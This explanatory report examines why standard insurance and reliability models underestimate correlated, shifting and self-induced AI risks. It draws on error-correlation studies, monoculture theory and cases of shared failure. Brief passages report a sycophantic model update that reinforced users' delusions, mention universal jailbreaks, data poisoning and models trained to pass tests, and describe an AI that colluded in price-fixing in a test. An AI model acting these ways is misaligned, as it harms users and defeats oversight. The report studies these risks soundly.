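# Catastrophic AI Risks That Are Correlated, Shifting or Self-Induced, and Why Standard Risk Models Miss Them

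## What standard risk models assume

Insurers, engineers and regulators estimate most risks by looking up how often something went wrong in the past and how much damage it did, then assuming both numbers will hold. This works for car crashes, kitchen fires and worn-out bearings because those risks meet three conditions that are rarely stated: one accident does not make another more or less likely, next year resembles last year, and estimating the risk does not change it.

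AI risks fit these conditions poorly. Companies build thousands of separate products on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind services such as ChatGPT, so the risks are correlated: one defect can appear in many products at once. The risks are also non-stationary, meaning that their size and frequency change over time, because developers replace their models within months. And they are partly endogenous: developers, users, attackers and to some extent the models themselves react to tests and safeguards, and their reactions change the risks. Most of the data come from ordinary losses, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, and there are almost no data on the catastrophes that people worry about most.

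### Frequency times severity

In its simplest form, risk is the expected number of losses in a period (frequency) times the average cost of each loss (severity). A bakery whose ovens fail twice a year at $3,000 a time has an expected loss of $6,000 a year. It is useful to consider the two factors separately because different things change them. The open actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives the example of an insurer that grows by relaxing its standards for new customers. The insurer may have more losses without having larger ones, whereas inflation can raise the cost of each loss without changing the number of losses.

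*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes how insurers estimate the number and size of claims. An actuary groups firms by industry, size and IT security, then fits one distribution to the number of claims and another to their size. Every firm in a group pays the same premium, which is the expected cost of claims per firm plus a "safety loading", a margin against ruin in bad years.

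Insurers have few past claims to fit a risk model to for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with limited human supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes estimating risk as severity × probability × usage. Usage is included because a firm that occasionally summarises a document runs far less risk than a firm with the same revenue that uses fleets of customer-service agents. Probability would be estimated from tests of the system under realistic conditions, and the upper end of severity from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as they can.

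Reliability engineers estimate failure rates from test data. If ten pumps run for a combined 5,000 hours and break down five times, the estimated rate is one failure per 1,000 hours. The US National Academies, writing about reliability tests for defence equipment, explain that this calculation assumes failure times follow a single exponential distribution, so the number of failures in a total test time T follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT, where λ is the failure rate. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that a pump that has already run for 400 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This assumption is reasonable for some components but wrong for anything that wears out.

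### The compound Poisson model

Put a Poisson count of losses together with a random cost for each, and the result is the compound Poisson model, the simplest standard description of total loss:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t. N(t) is the number of losses by then, a Poisson count with mean λt, where λ is the average number of losses per year and t is the number of years. Z₁ is the cost of the first loss, Z₂ the cost of the next, and so on up to the last one. Every Z is a separate draw from one severity distribution, and the draws have nothing to do with each other or with how many there are. Writing E for an average, the mean and variance are

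Mean = λt · E[Z]

Variance = λt · E[Z²]

The mean total cost is again frequency times severity. Awiszus and colleagues give a general formula for the variance, E[N]·Var(Z) + Var(N)·(E[Z])², where N is the number of events and Z is the cost of each. A Poisson count has a mean and variance of λt, so the formula simplifies to λt times the average squared cost.

Because the formula squares the size of each loss, large losses add disproportionately to the variance. Ten losses a year of $1 million each and one loss every ten years of $100 million have the same mean, $10 million a year. Their standard deviations (the square root of the variance, and the usual measure of how far a typical year strays from the mean) are about $3.2 million and $32 million. An insurer that looked only at the mean would charge the same for both and hold far too little capital against the second. With a heavy-tailed distribution,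 where rare and very large losses account for much of the total, E[Z²] is also hard to estimate, because the result depends heavily on whether the record happens to include one of those losses. Trout and colleagues see signs that losses from AI agents are moving toward such a distribution, with fewer incidents per unit of use but a rising maximum loss per incident.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula in studying AI catastrophes, but calls it simplistic. It adds that even this version requires someone to specify the distribution of Z, which is hard if nobody can list what might go wrong.

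### Independence, stationarity, exogeneity

Independence means that one loss carries no information about another. For example, a kitchen fire in one town does not make a kitchen fire in a distant town more likely. The formula also requires the number of losses to be unrelated to their size, and this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Awiszus and colleagues cite Sun, Xu and Zhao (2020), who found that frequency and severity rise together in hacking breaches. A plausible reason is that a firm with weak defences gets hacked more often and loses more each time.

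Stationarity means that λ and the severity distribution do not change over time. A factory that makes the same kettle to the same design for ten years can expect about the same share of returns in the tenth year as in the first, so its old records remain good evidence of future returns.

Exogeneity means that losses come from outside the system and that measuring or managing them does not change them. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin (2002) distinguished between shocks that reach financial markets from outside and shocks that the markets themselves generate and amplify. In *Financial Risk Forecasting*, Danielsson (2025) compares roulette, where the players' actions do not affect the risk, with poker, where they do. He also compares carrying an umbrella, which does not change the weather, with buying a futures contract for protection, which is itself a trade in the market and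 so can affect prices.

Exogeneity is the easiest of these assumptions to overlook because actuaries seldom write it down. Awiszus and colleagues carefully list the conditions of the frequency-severity model but do not include it. The formula takes λ as an input and has no term through which an estimate of λ could change λ.

### A thousand deployments

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI deployments, each with a 1% chance per year of a single $1 million loss. The mean is 10 losses, or $10 million, a year whether or not the losses are independent, but the spread around that mean depends heavily on whether they are.

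Write n for the number of deployments, p for the yearly chance of a loss at each, and r for the correlation between any two of them. Count a deployment as 1 if it has a loss and 0 if not. Its variance is p(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, n·p(1−p), plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are n(n−1) such pairs, and each contributes r·p(1−p). Collecting terms,

Variance of the number of losses = n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)r]

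With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the part outside the square bracket is 9.9. If r is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation is √9.9, or about 3.1 losses. If r is 0.05, the bracket equals 50.95 and the standard deviation is about 22. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 70. Here, a correlation of 0.05, which would be negligible in most social science, multiplies the standard deviation by about seven.

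| Correlation (r) | Chance of a loss at one deployment, given a loss at another | Standard deviation, 1,000 deployments | Per deployment | Per deployment, if the insurer covers 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $3.1 million | $3,100 | $300 |
| 0.05 | 6% | $22 million | $22,500 | $22,300 |
| 0.5 | about 50% | $70 million | $70,400 | $70,400 |

The last two columns show why adding policies stops helping. When losses are independent, their total standard deviation grows with the square root of n while premium income grows with n, so selling more policies makes the insurer safer. When r is above zero, each pair of policies also adds to the variance. There are about n² pairs, so for large n the standard deviation grows in proportion to n, and the uncertainty per policy cannot fall below √(r·p(1−p)) times the size of a loss. At r = 0.05 that minimum is about $22,200 for a policy whose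 expected loss is only $10,000, and a hundredfold increase in customers barely reduces the uncertainty per policy. Any number of deployments with pairwise correlation r spread risk no better than 1/r independent ones would, which is 20 at r = 0.05 and 2 at r = 0.5.

This formula determines only the variance. Two portfolios with the same mean and the same r can still have very different worst years, so actuaries also model the whole joint distribution, often with functions called copulas.

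### Which risks insurers can take on

Insurance scholars judge whether a risk is insurable using a checklist that goes back to Berliner (1982). *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) lists nine criteria, grouped as actuarial, market and societal. Its central principle is the law of large numbers, by which the average loss varies less as an insurer pools more mutually independent risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts eight criteria in Berliner, condenses them to six and applies those to AI. It places hallucination (a model presenting something false as fact) at the opposite end of the range of insurability from foundation model concentration (many businesses depending on the same few providers).

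| Criterion | What it requires | Hallucination | Foundation model concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Assessability | The insurer can estimate probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Independence | Losses do not arrive together | Met | Violated |
| Bounded maximum loss | The worst case has a limit | Met | Violated |
| Economic feasibility | Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Met | Violated |
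| No intent or moral hazard | The insured neither causes the loss deliberately nor takes less care once covered | Met | Met |

These are the researchers' judgements, based on insurers' public materials and catalogues of AI threats. The "met" rating for independence under hallucination is somewhat doubtful. Leung and colleagues reason that such events are often independent from one deployment to the next. But if two companies run the same model and it gives both the same wrong answer, their losses are correlated, as the right-hand column describes. How often this happens has to be measured, and the insurability of ordinary AI losses depends on the result.

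The checklist covers the three assumptions unevenly. Independence has its own row. Stationarity is only implicit in assessability, since past losses are a poor guide to the probability of future ones if the process has changed. Exogeneity appears only as moral hazard, the insured's response to being covered. The checklist has no row for an attacker who studies the safeguards an insurer demands, or for a developer who trains a model to do well on the test that sets its premium. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies, but this does not show that the risks fail the checklist. Leung and colleagues treat an exclusion as a commercial choice, since other carriers openly offer cover for many of the same risks.

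### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Insurers and AI safety researchers mean different things by catastrophic risk. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers use the term for unlikely, severe events that cause losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Private insurers can cover much of this risk. Trout and colleagues think losses in the low tens of billions would strain the market but not exceed what it can pay. They compare such losses to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a failure at a single security-software company cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

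People who work on AI policy tend to mean something that starts where this range ends. Trout and colleagues call it "societal-scale" risk and draw the line at about $50 billion. Their reference points are the attacks of 11 September 2001, at roughly $150 billion in US losses, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at roughly $20 trillion, both in 2026 dollars. The four classes of AI catastrophe that Carpenter and colleagues take from the research literature have the same character:

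- disruption of critical infrastructure such as air and ground transport
- compromise of power generation and the grid
- the design and possible release of new pathogens
- military escalation, up to unauthorised control of nuclear weapons

Above all of these some researchers place human extinction, which no institution can insure.

The two vocabularies overlap only in part, and the losses from a pandemic are around 100,000 times the insurer's threshold. The dollar figures also depend on what is counted. Lost lives and property make up about $56 billion of the $150 billion for September 2001, and most of the rest came from frightened people and firms changing what they did. Counting only direct damage would put that event barely over the $50 billion line.

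The distinction also matters for the thousand deployments. No single loss exceeds $1 million, but if half the deployments fail in the same year, the insurer owes $500 million. That is a catastrophe in the insurance sense, though an AI safety researcher would be unlikely to call it one.

### Old tools, missing numbers

Actuaries already model some risks that change over time or are correlated. Life insurers have long modelled death rates that drift, and property insurers know that one storm can hit many houses. Awiszus and colleagues describe the standard methods for cyber risk. A Poisson process with a rate that varies over time represents trends. A Cox process represents dependence by making the rate itself random and tied to shared factors, such as the discovery of a flaw in widely used software. Claims are correlated until those factors are known, and independent once they are. Awiszus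 and colleagues think these classical methods can handle isolated losses and shared vulnerabilities, but that contagion between connected firms and strategic behaviour require network models and game theory.

The formulas exist, but it is an open question whether anyone can estimate their inputs for AI. The thousand deployments show why that is hard. A correlation of 0.05 could arise from a shared fault that occurs about one year in six and gives every deployment a 6% chance of a loss, which means roughly 60 losses in the bad year and none in the other five. A correlation of 0.5 could arise from a fault that occurs one year in fifty and causes losses in half the deployments. Both faults produce an average of 10 losses a year. An insurer facing the second fault would have about a four-in-five chance of seeing no losses in ten years of records, and might well conclude that its premiums were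 too high.

More customers would not correct the mistake, because a million deployments watched for one year still amount to one observation of whether the shared fault appeared. Only more years of data would help, and companies have been selling products built on foundation models for less than ten years.

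## How often AI systems fail on the same cases

Insurers may need decades of loss data to learn how correlated AI failures are. Researchers can learn part of this sooner by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they are wrong together. In most of these tests, the errors of different models have correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, well above the 0.05 that multiplied the standard deviation by seven in the example of a thousand deployments. However, the tests measure correlations between answers, not between yearly losses, and some of the figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them.

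### Why separate systems make the same mistakes

The simplest case is two products that run the same model. If the model has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, a pharmacy's chatbot and a hospital's chatbot will both tend to repeat the mistake, though their answers will sometimes differ because models generate text partly at random.

Models from different companies also have a lot in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) points out that all the major developers train their models on large parts of the public internet, so the models learn from the same stories and assumptions. The developers also use the same basic neural network design, the transformer, and finish training in similar ways. In preference tuning, developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. If the judges at different companies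 prefer the same kind of answer, the models may converge on it.

Systems can also share errors that come from outside the model. Businesses copy each other's prompts, and systems that search the web often find the same pages. Two unrelated models that read the same out-of-date tax table will both get the tax wrong.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), the main source of the term, showed that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock to the shared algorithm.

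In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own equally accurate ranking, it would get its own first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is on average a better hire than its second, which is true of some standard models of ranking. Under that assumption, the second firm does better with its own ranking if it is as accurate as the vendor's.

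If the algorithm gradually improves, it reaches a level of accuracy that exactly makes up for the lost independence. At that level, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with or without it. But the firm would do better if its rival relied on human judgement, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Just above that level, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had relied on their own judgement.

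The theorem shows that such a level of accuracy exists, but a sufficiently accurate algorithm still beats independent judgement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare can fall in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The farmer's original worry matters more for catastrophic losses, and its seriousness depends on how much real models' errors overlap.

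### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. On HELM, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

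The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two models could pick the same wrong answer without sharing anything else.

More accurate models agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, having the same developer (7 points) or the same architecture (8 points) adds more than the same increase in accuracy (5 points). Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

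Joint failures can become rarer even as models' errors become more correlated, because better models also make fewer errors. If two models each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability p² + r·p(1−p). Suppose p falls from 10% to 1% while r rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Joint failures then fall from 4.6% to 0.8%. But an engineer who assumed independence would expect 1% and then 0.01%, underestimating the rate by a factor of about 5 for the old models and 80 for the new ones.

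Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real résumés and 20 models. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 firms. In the simulation, around 20% were. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case competent recruiters would have rejected them too.

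### Forecasts that miss together

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 with those of the other two. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes". Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, since the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near-certainty, and the average correlation changed only from 0.77 to 0.78.

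Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". That description is too strong, because part of the correlation arises from measuring every forecaster's error on a question against the same outcome. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% every time, give or take an independent 10 points, will have errors with a correlation of about 0.96. A high correlation therefore shows that averaging the models' forecasts removes little of the error, but it does not prove that the models reason alike. The models are also several generations old.

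Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had passed to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast before that month with its forecast three months later. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the truth. After allowing for the truth, the models' remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are skilled and may be less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

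If anything, the models may have learned their biases from people. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT existed, the crowd's biases by topic correlated with the models' biases at 0.87. But there were only five topics, and the correlation disappeared on later questions.

### Counting independent opinions

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent opinions. Suppose n forecasters each make errors with variance v, and any two have correlation r. As with the thousand deployments, the variance of their total error is n·v·[1 + (n−1)r]. Averaging divides this by n², so

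Variance of the average error = v·[1 + (n−1)r] / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

Effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)r]

This equals n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The same limit stopped the insurer from diversifying by selling more policies. At r = 0.7, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.37 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.43.

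*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to simulated markets in which AI traders bet on answers and the price acts as a forecast. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each had $100 to bet on questions about popular misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. Varying the number of traders from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

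Seeing the market price might have led the traders to err together, but copies of a model that answered separately, with no market, still had an average correlation of 0.68. For models from different families, the average was 0.40.

Preference tuning explains part of this correlation. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this tuning, and the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. All these models date from 2024, and most are small. Questions about misconceptions may also exaggerate the overlap, since models learn the same misconceptions from the same text.

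Panels of AI judges, which developers use to grade other models' output, provide more evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors.

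Mixing developers helped little in Kohli's panel, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both newer than the models in the forecasting study. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its panel was still more accurate than any single member, so correlated judges can be worth combining.

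*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors among ten open models used as judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Its headline correlation between the models' errors is 0.83, but a few enormous errors inflate that figure, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67.

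| Source | Systems | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | 3 models, 3 developers | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models | 0.64–0.83 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models, 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 open models | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

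The formula above gives the effective numbers for Spiro and the 15 small models, and the correlation in the last row. The tasks differ too much to rank the rows, but no group in the table was equivalent to more than four independent systems.

### Two agents on the same job

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents and varied how much the two had in common. One agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed it to the other. Each had a "contract", a list of rules such as applying the refund policy correctly or staying under a transaction limit. Ordinary code checked compliance, which avoided the errors an AI judge could add. The main experiment had 18,000 tasks, and the researchers fixed its hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

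The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second agent ran the same model for 6,000 missions, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B for another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B for the rest.

| | Same model | Same vendor, different model | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | Mistral Small 24B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| First agent's failure rate | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent's failure rate | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
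| Both failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.5% |
| Log odds ratio | 6.66 | 4.88 | 4.67 |

When the same model filled both roles, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90%) of those. Both agents failed on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected at these failure rates if the agents had failed independently.

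The log odds ratio measures how strongly the two agents' failures are associated. It is the logarithm of the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. A value of zero means the failures are independent. Using a different model from the same vendor lowered the log odds ratio by about 1.8, and using one from another vendor lowered it by about 2.0. Both reductions are statistically clear. The difference between these reductions was 0.2, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.5, so the experiment found no reliable further gain from changing vendor. The researchers had predicted a further gain, and report that the prediction failed.

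In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can spoil the second agent's input, which would link their failures even if the models had nothing in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents worked separately, and again found that sharing a model strengthened the correlation between their failures. One of these experiments included a pair of agents that ran the same model throughout, whatever the researchers did to a third agent. That pair's correlation did not change detectably, so something else about the runs is unlikely to have caused the effect.

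The main results come from small models with failure rates near 40%, and from only one alternative model per vendor. Failures were rare but still strongly linked in another run with a much stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, where the second agent failed on all 33 missions that Grok failed. The paper also gives a way to certify reliability without assuming that failures are independent.

### Unequal failure rates and hard questions

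The table shows more overlap with a different vendor's model (79.5% with Gemma) than with one from the same vendor (73.6% with Ministral) because the models fail at different rates. Ministral failed on 3,046 missions and its partner on 2,355, so their overlap could not have exceeded 77% even if Ministral had failed on every mission that its partner failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on the log odds ratio because it does not have this ceiling, though they chose it after seeing the data. Their pre-registered statistic leads to the same conclusion about sharing a model.

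For someone who wants a backup agent, a more useful measure from the same counts is how often the second agent succeeded where the first failed. A copy of the first agent met its contract on 8% of the missions that the first failed, Ministral on 3% and Gemma on 13%. Ministral did worse than a copy because it is a weaker model. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a different vendor from the effect of a more capable model.

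Question difficulty also complicates the results, because two AI systems that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will have correlated errors even if they share nothing else. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Garg worked on both papers.) They fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each AI system an ability. The correlation that remained was much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs.

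But Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so when every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlation nearly disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other developers. They conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the matter. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of models, they found clusters that follow developers and model families, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture.

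Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on the main dataset, and at most about a third on any dataset. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for language models, though, because they may all fail on a sentence that people find easy.

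Whether to subtract the shared failures caused by case difficulty depends on how the figure will be used. A company that uses one model to check another needs the full figure, because it suffers every joint failure, whatever the cause. If it is deciding whether to pay for a different second model, it needs the adjusted figure to estimate how much of the overlap a different model could remove.

### From shared answers to shared losses

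None of these correlations can go directly into the formula for the thousand deployments, because the studies give every system the same cases, while real deployments mostly handle different ones. If two shops use identical chatbots, both chatbots would fail on the same questions, but the shops' customers ask different questions. As long as the mix of questions is stable and the error rate is known, the shops' yearly error counts will be close to independent.

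This partly supports the insurance researchers' rating of hallucination as an independent risk. But the rating fails when an event, such as a change in the law or a false news report, gives many systems the same input at once. A correlation of 0.4 or 0.7 between their errors then makes their losses correlated too. The test results also apply directly wherever one AI system checks another's work, because both process the same case.

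### Training models to fail differently

In November 2026 Kleinberg returned to the subject in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), which asks whether a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

A trained model has some chance q of getting a particular case wrong. If k models are each trained on their own independent data, the chance that all of them get it wrong is q^k. With q at 10% and three models, that is one in a thousand. If they are all trained on the same data, that chance depends on where the errors come from.

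Models sometimes fail on the same cases because their training data lack the information needed to get those cases right. Suppose 0.1% of a bank's creditworthy applicants belong to an unusual group, and its training records happen to include none of them. Every model trained on those records may reject the whole group, however many times the bank retrains. A sample of 1,000 records misses such a group 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and to 0.1% about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing this extra data.

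In other cases the errors come from random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values, and retraining on the same data can help. The proof requires a "replicable" training method, which usually gives the same answer on a case when it is rerun with the same random choices but a fresh sample of data. Let ρ be the chance that the two answers differ. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of training sets, the chance that all k models fail is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, that chance is at most 0.8% for at least nine in ten training sets.

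Cohen and colleagues usually prefer the simpler method of dividing the data and training each model on its own part, because replicable training needs so much data. Each model is then less accurate, but in some problems two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against failing together than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

The paper is entirely theoretical and deals with yes-or-no decisions that have a fixed right answer. It leaves open how well these methods work when the models share a pretrained component, as is normal for companies that build on foundation models. Two companies can fine-tune the same foundation model on separate data and still inherit the same gaps from it.

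## How one fault reaches many systems at once

Two products with the same flaw cause losses at the same time only if something exposes the flaw in both. Trout and colleagues sort the ways this can happen into three groups. In a single point of failure, many products depend on one component, such as a model provider or a cloud host, and that component fails. In a shared weakness, products with no supplier in common have the same flaw, and one outside event exposes it in all of them. In systemic risk, agents interact, and a fault in one spreads to others or grows as they respond to each other.

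Each group needs a different remedy. A company can protect itself from a supplier's failure by keeping a second supplier. But a second supplier helps little if both suppliers' models have the same weakness, and the company's agents can still act on bad messages from someone else's agents, whichever suppliers it uses.

### Single points of failure

The best-known case is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. The company sent out a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers crashed at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. They crashed because they had all installed the same file, not because anyone had attacked them or because they had infected each other.

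AI products also depend on a few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80% of the foundation model market. These figures are only a rough guide to how many agents would fail together, because nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on the same providers.

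Even a rough figure can be used in the formula for the thousand deployments. If three providers serve 80% of deployments, two deployments picked at random share one of the three at least 21% of the time. (The minimum, 3 × 0.267², occurs when the three have equal shares.) Suppose losses at deployments with the same provider have a correlation of 0.25, and all other losses are independent. The average correlation across the portfolio is then at least 0.05, and a correlation of 0.05 was enough to multiply the insurer's standard deviation by seven.

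A provider can also cause harm without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to be more agreeable. The new version was sycophantic enough to reinforce some users' delusions, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Until then, one company's decision affected the answers in every conversation that used the new version. This kind of fault is harder to notice than an outage because the product still appears to work, so the harm builds up until somebody sees a pattern. OpenAI could at least undo the change centrally, whereas technicians had to repair many of the computers in the CrowdStrike outage by hand.

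Developers can often keep a product on a fixed version of a model, which protects it from a sudden update. The protection ends when the provider retires that version, and many businesses then have to change models at about the same time.

Widely used applications and tools are single points of failure too. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer records. Security researchers found most documented flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

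A provider's failure might do less damage than its market share suggests, for two reasons. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. These backups should work well against outages. They would help less against a fault like GPT-4o's, because software switches to the backup only when it detects a failure, and a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one. The tests in the previous section also found that models from different families share many of their errors.

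### A weakness that many models share

If someone found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that makes models from every major developer ignore their safety rules, every company running one of those models would be exposed on the same day, even if no two of them shared a supplier. Attackers could get a similar result by planting harmful text in data that several developers train on, or by finding a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that many developers use to connect models to tools.

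The outside event can also be a new model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model can raise risk without malfunctioning. If attackers get access to it, every company with unpatched software is in more danger, including companies that use no AI.

Sometimes many companies face new losses at once even though their computer systems behave as before. If an appeals court makes companies liable for their chatbots' advice, advice that cost them nothing the day before becomes expensive for all of them. Trout and colleagues point to the 1980s, when unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the market for commercial liability insurance close to collapse.

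So far, the technical attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of none that had persisted or caused a major loss. They think fast patching is an underrated reason for this. Developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months, so a hidden weakness has less time to cause losses than asbestos had. But fast updates can also spread faults. CrowdStrike's faulty file and OpenAI's sycophantic model were both updates, and they did so much harm at once because they reached so many customers so quickly.

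### Faults that spread between agents

For failures among interacting agents, Trout and colleagues use a taxonomy from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which has three categories:

- **Miscoordination:** agents fail to fit their actions together. Two warehouse agents might each leave an order for the other to ship.
- **Conflict:** agents pursue incompatible goals. Two purchasing agents might bid up the price of the same scarce part.
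- **Collusion:** agents cooperate against the interests of users or society. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

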